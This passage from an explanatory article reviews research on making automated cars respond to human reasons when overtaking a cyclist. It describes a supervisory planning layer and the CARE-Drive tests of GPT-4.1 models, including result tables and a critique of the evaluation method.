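The planner compares paths by adding up penalties for length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and breaking traffic rules. Normally the penalty for crossing the line is so high that the planner treats the opposite lane much like an obstacle. After a trigger, it can temporarily lower that penalty to allow overtaking.

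In the simulation, a car without the layer followed the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the layer, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, the car overtook, and it arrived after 18 seconds. The layer needed no changes to the controller, so a manufacturer could in principle add it to an existing system.

The mechanism works, but the experts might not have approved of the car crossing the line because the driver's patience ran out. None of the 17 experts put the passenger first, and the Delft principle forbids breaking a rule only for the occupants' convenience. The cyclist probably benefited too, because the car stopped following closely, but the layer doesn't check for that benefit before the car crosses. All three people have the same threshold, so the order of priority doesn't affect the decision.

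The policymaker's threshold also hardly constrains the car. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, as in the trajectory study, a car in the middle of the opposite lane is 1.75 metres past the line and scores 0.705, just above the threshold. It could stay there indefinitely without triggering a new path. The Waymo taxi that spent about half a minute on the wrong side of the road in San Francisco could have passed this test. Making the policymaker's score fall with time spent across the line, as the driver's score does with waiting, would fix this.

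The companion paper does not specify how the planner should choose among the alternatives after a trigger. To make that choice, the trajectory study generates several paths at that point and ranks them with the weighted scores. Suryana and colleagues warn that a threshold can't capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass on a hilly road with limited visibility.

The scores leave a record, so after a crash an investigator could see whose score fell, and when, before the car changed its path. This could help trace responsibility, although someone would still be accountable for choosing the value of 0.7.

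### How CARE-Drive tests an AI model

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Because the model doesn't expose its intermediate steps, engineers can't easily apply a scoring formula to them. *CARE-Drive*, published in February 2026, therefore tests whether the model's decision changes when its instructions include human reasons.

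The model receives a description of the scene and an image from the driver's viewpoint, made with the driving simulator CARLA. The cyclist is 10 metres ahead, riding at an assumed 13 km/h. The model must choose between overtaking across the double line and staying behind. It receives the reasons as a policy that covers all thirteen categories, always puts avoiding physical harm first, and gives principles for weighing the rest against each other.

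The first stage looks for a combination of model and instructions that reliably gives the experts' answer, which *CARE-Drive* takes to be "overtake". The road is empty, and the car has been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds. The team tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 30 times for each combination:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
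| Human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, and think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, and compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

(The numbers are how often the model overtook. Without the reasons it never did, whichever way of thinking the instructions asked for.)

The team then tried the two best combinations in other situations, with either a long or a short explanation. The car had again been waiting for 24 seconds:

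| Situation | Step by step, long | Compare options, long | Step by step, short | Compare options, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from a collision | 30% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind, no oncoming car | 17% | 40% | 10% | 3% |

For the second stage, the team chose the instructions that told the model to compare both options, partly because with them the model still overtook 93% of the time when a car was oncoming. *CARE-Drive* counts this as strong agreement with the experts. But the experts were not asked about an oncoming car. They judged a road with an empty opposite lane, and several accepted overtaking only on that condition.

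### Which factors changed the decision

In the second stage, an oncoming car was always present. The team varied the time to a collision with it (from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds), the waiting time behind the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds), whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and the length of the explanation. This makes 120 combinations, each with 30 runs. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of overtaking, gave these results:

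| Change from the starting point | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (1.7 seconds to collision, 12 seconds of waiting, nobody behind, no hurry, long explanation) | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of waiting | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

The most reassuring result is that the model overtook far more often when the oncoming car left it more time. But the text gave this time, and the image stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use a stated time, but not that it can judge the gap from a camera image.

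A vehicle behind raised the odds of overtaking nearly fourfold. But in the first stage, with no oncoming traffic, a vehicle behind lowered the overtaking rate from 77% to 40%, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 30 runs per condition. If the model were responding to the delay for the people behind, that delay should matter at least as much when the opposite lane is empty.

The model was less likely to overtake when the passenger was in a hurry. The team had expected the opposite, because time pressure makes human drivers more assertive. Ignoring the passenger's hurry would be consistent with the experts' views, since they put the passenger last. It is harder to find a reason on the list for not overtaking *because* the passenger is in a hurry. Perhaps the model associates hurry with recklessness.

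Waiting time had no clear effect (p = 0.70), although longer waits should strengthen both the comfort and efficiency reasons for overtaking. All three waiting times exceeded the cyclist's limit of 10 seconds, so the test may have missed an effect at shorter times. Still, the result contrasts with the supervisory layer, in which waiting is what makes the car overtake.

The length of the explanation had the largest effect, although it isn't a reason for any driving decision. Asking for a few sentences cut the odds of overtaking by more than 98%. Long answers would be hard to use in traffic because they took 17 to 20 seconds on average, and an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would pass before the answer arrived. Short answers took 4 to 6 seconds.

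Related work suggests that the language of a prompt can also affect driving decisions, though it shouldn't affect a car that tracks human reasons. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) gave three language models text descriptions of everyday scenes, including following a cyclist, and asked them to choose an aggressive, neutral or conservative action. The models became more protective when vulnerable road users were present, but they also tended to choose more assertive actions when the prompt was in French or Chinese than when it was in English. Bao and colleagues checked their translations to rule out differences in meaning or tone.

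### Obeying the prompt or responding to reasons

Going from 0 to 30 overtakes out of 30 is a large effect, and the added text clearly caused it, because nothing else changed. It is less clear which part of the text caused it. The policy has the model weigh legality against other considerations, which amounts to permission to break a traffic rule. A single sentence such as "You may cross a solid line if it is safe" might have had the same effect without mentioning any of the experts' reasons.

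Closer agreement with the experts can't show whether the model weighs their reasons, because the same 18 people supplied both the reasons and the correct answer. If those reasons had led some of them to favour overtaking, a model that simply goes along with what its instructions suggest will favour it too. The model never overtook without the list of reasons, although *CARE-Drive* describes the list as neutral about the outcome. The team also selected the instructions that produced the most agreement with the experts, so high agreement in the first stage was partly a result of the selection. The paper acknowledges this, and adds that its evidence concerns behaviour and doesn't show how the model uses reasons internally.

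The answer that the test treats as correct is also doubtful. *CARE-Drive* cites a clear majority of experts in favor of overtaking, but most of the 18 experts never said what the car should do. Under the principle the Delft team derived from the interviews, the car would probably stay behind the cyclist in this scene, so a model that applied the principle faithfully would count as misaligned.

With "overtake" as the only correct answer, a model that always overtakes gets a perfect score. A fairer test would include about as many scenes in which experts want the car to stay behind, chosen by experts who hadn't helped to write the list. The team could also change the instructions in ways that separate obedience from responsiveness:

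- Replace the list with one sentence of permission. If the model overtakes just as often, the list added nothing to the decision.
- Remove efficiency and comfort but keep the other reasons. A model that responds to reasons should overtake less, and the effects of waiting and of a vehicle behind should shrink.
- Keep the list and put a blind bend ahead. The same reasons now favour staying behind, so the decision should change.
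- Keep the reasons but reword, reorder or translate them. Nothing should change.

These variations follow from the two-part test for tracking. *CARE-Drive* always included all thirteen reasons in its second stage, so it couldn't show what happens when one is missing. Its code is public, and running the four variations on a newer model would be fairly cheap. *CARE-Drive* left out models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access, so its figures may not apply to the stronger models available in late 2026.

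### In simulation and on the road

All the work described in this section was done on a computer. The supervisory layer has been tried only with one simulated car and one cyclist, and the trajectory scores have been used only to rank four paths on an otherwise empty road.

*CARE-Drive* mostly used still images, followed by a small check in which the model directed a moving car in CARLA. The car matched the cyclist's speed while the software queried the model twice, and a third time if the answers differed. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind the cyclist when another car was coming. To save time, this check used short explanations, and with those the model hardly ever overtook when another car was approaching. The check therefore shows that a simulated car can carry out the model's decisions, but it doesn't test the finer responses to context found in the second stage.

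The only material from real roads so far is the original video of a Tesla behind a cyclist. The Delft group's driving-simulator experiment didn't use the scores. No cyclist, passenger or policymaker has yet said whether a path that scores 0.9 seems better than one that scores 0.7.

The trajectory study suggests that authorities could one day use such scores when approving vehicles, without needing access to a manufacturer's code. But Suryana writes in the dissertation that the results don't support direct regulatory use. Regulators would first have to agree on thresholds and weights, and the group would have to validate the method on a large scale. Engineers also need to check that repeated triggers don't make the controller unstable, and to test the layer at junctions, in merging traffic and among crowds of pedestrians. Suryana proposes scoring public recordings of automated cars, such as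 Waymo's, to see which reasons those cars already respond to.

A cautious first step on real roads would be to run the layer in a car that a person drives, without letting it control anything. The researchers could then compare when the driver's score drops with when drivers pull out to overtake. They could also ask cyclists on a closed track to press a button whenever the car behind makes them uneasy. If cyclists pressed it after 15 seconds instead of 5, the researchers could correct the formula before any car acted on it.
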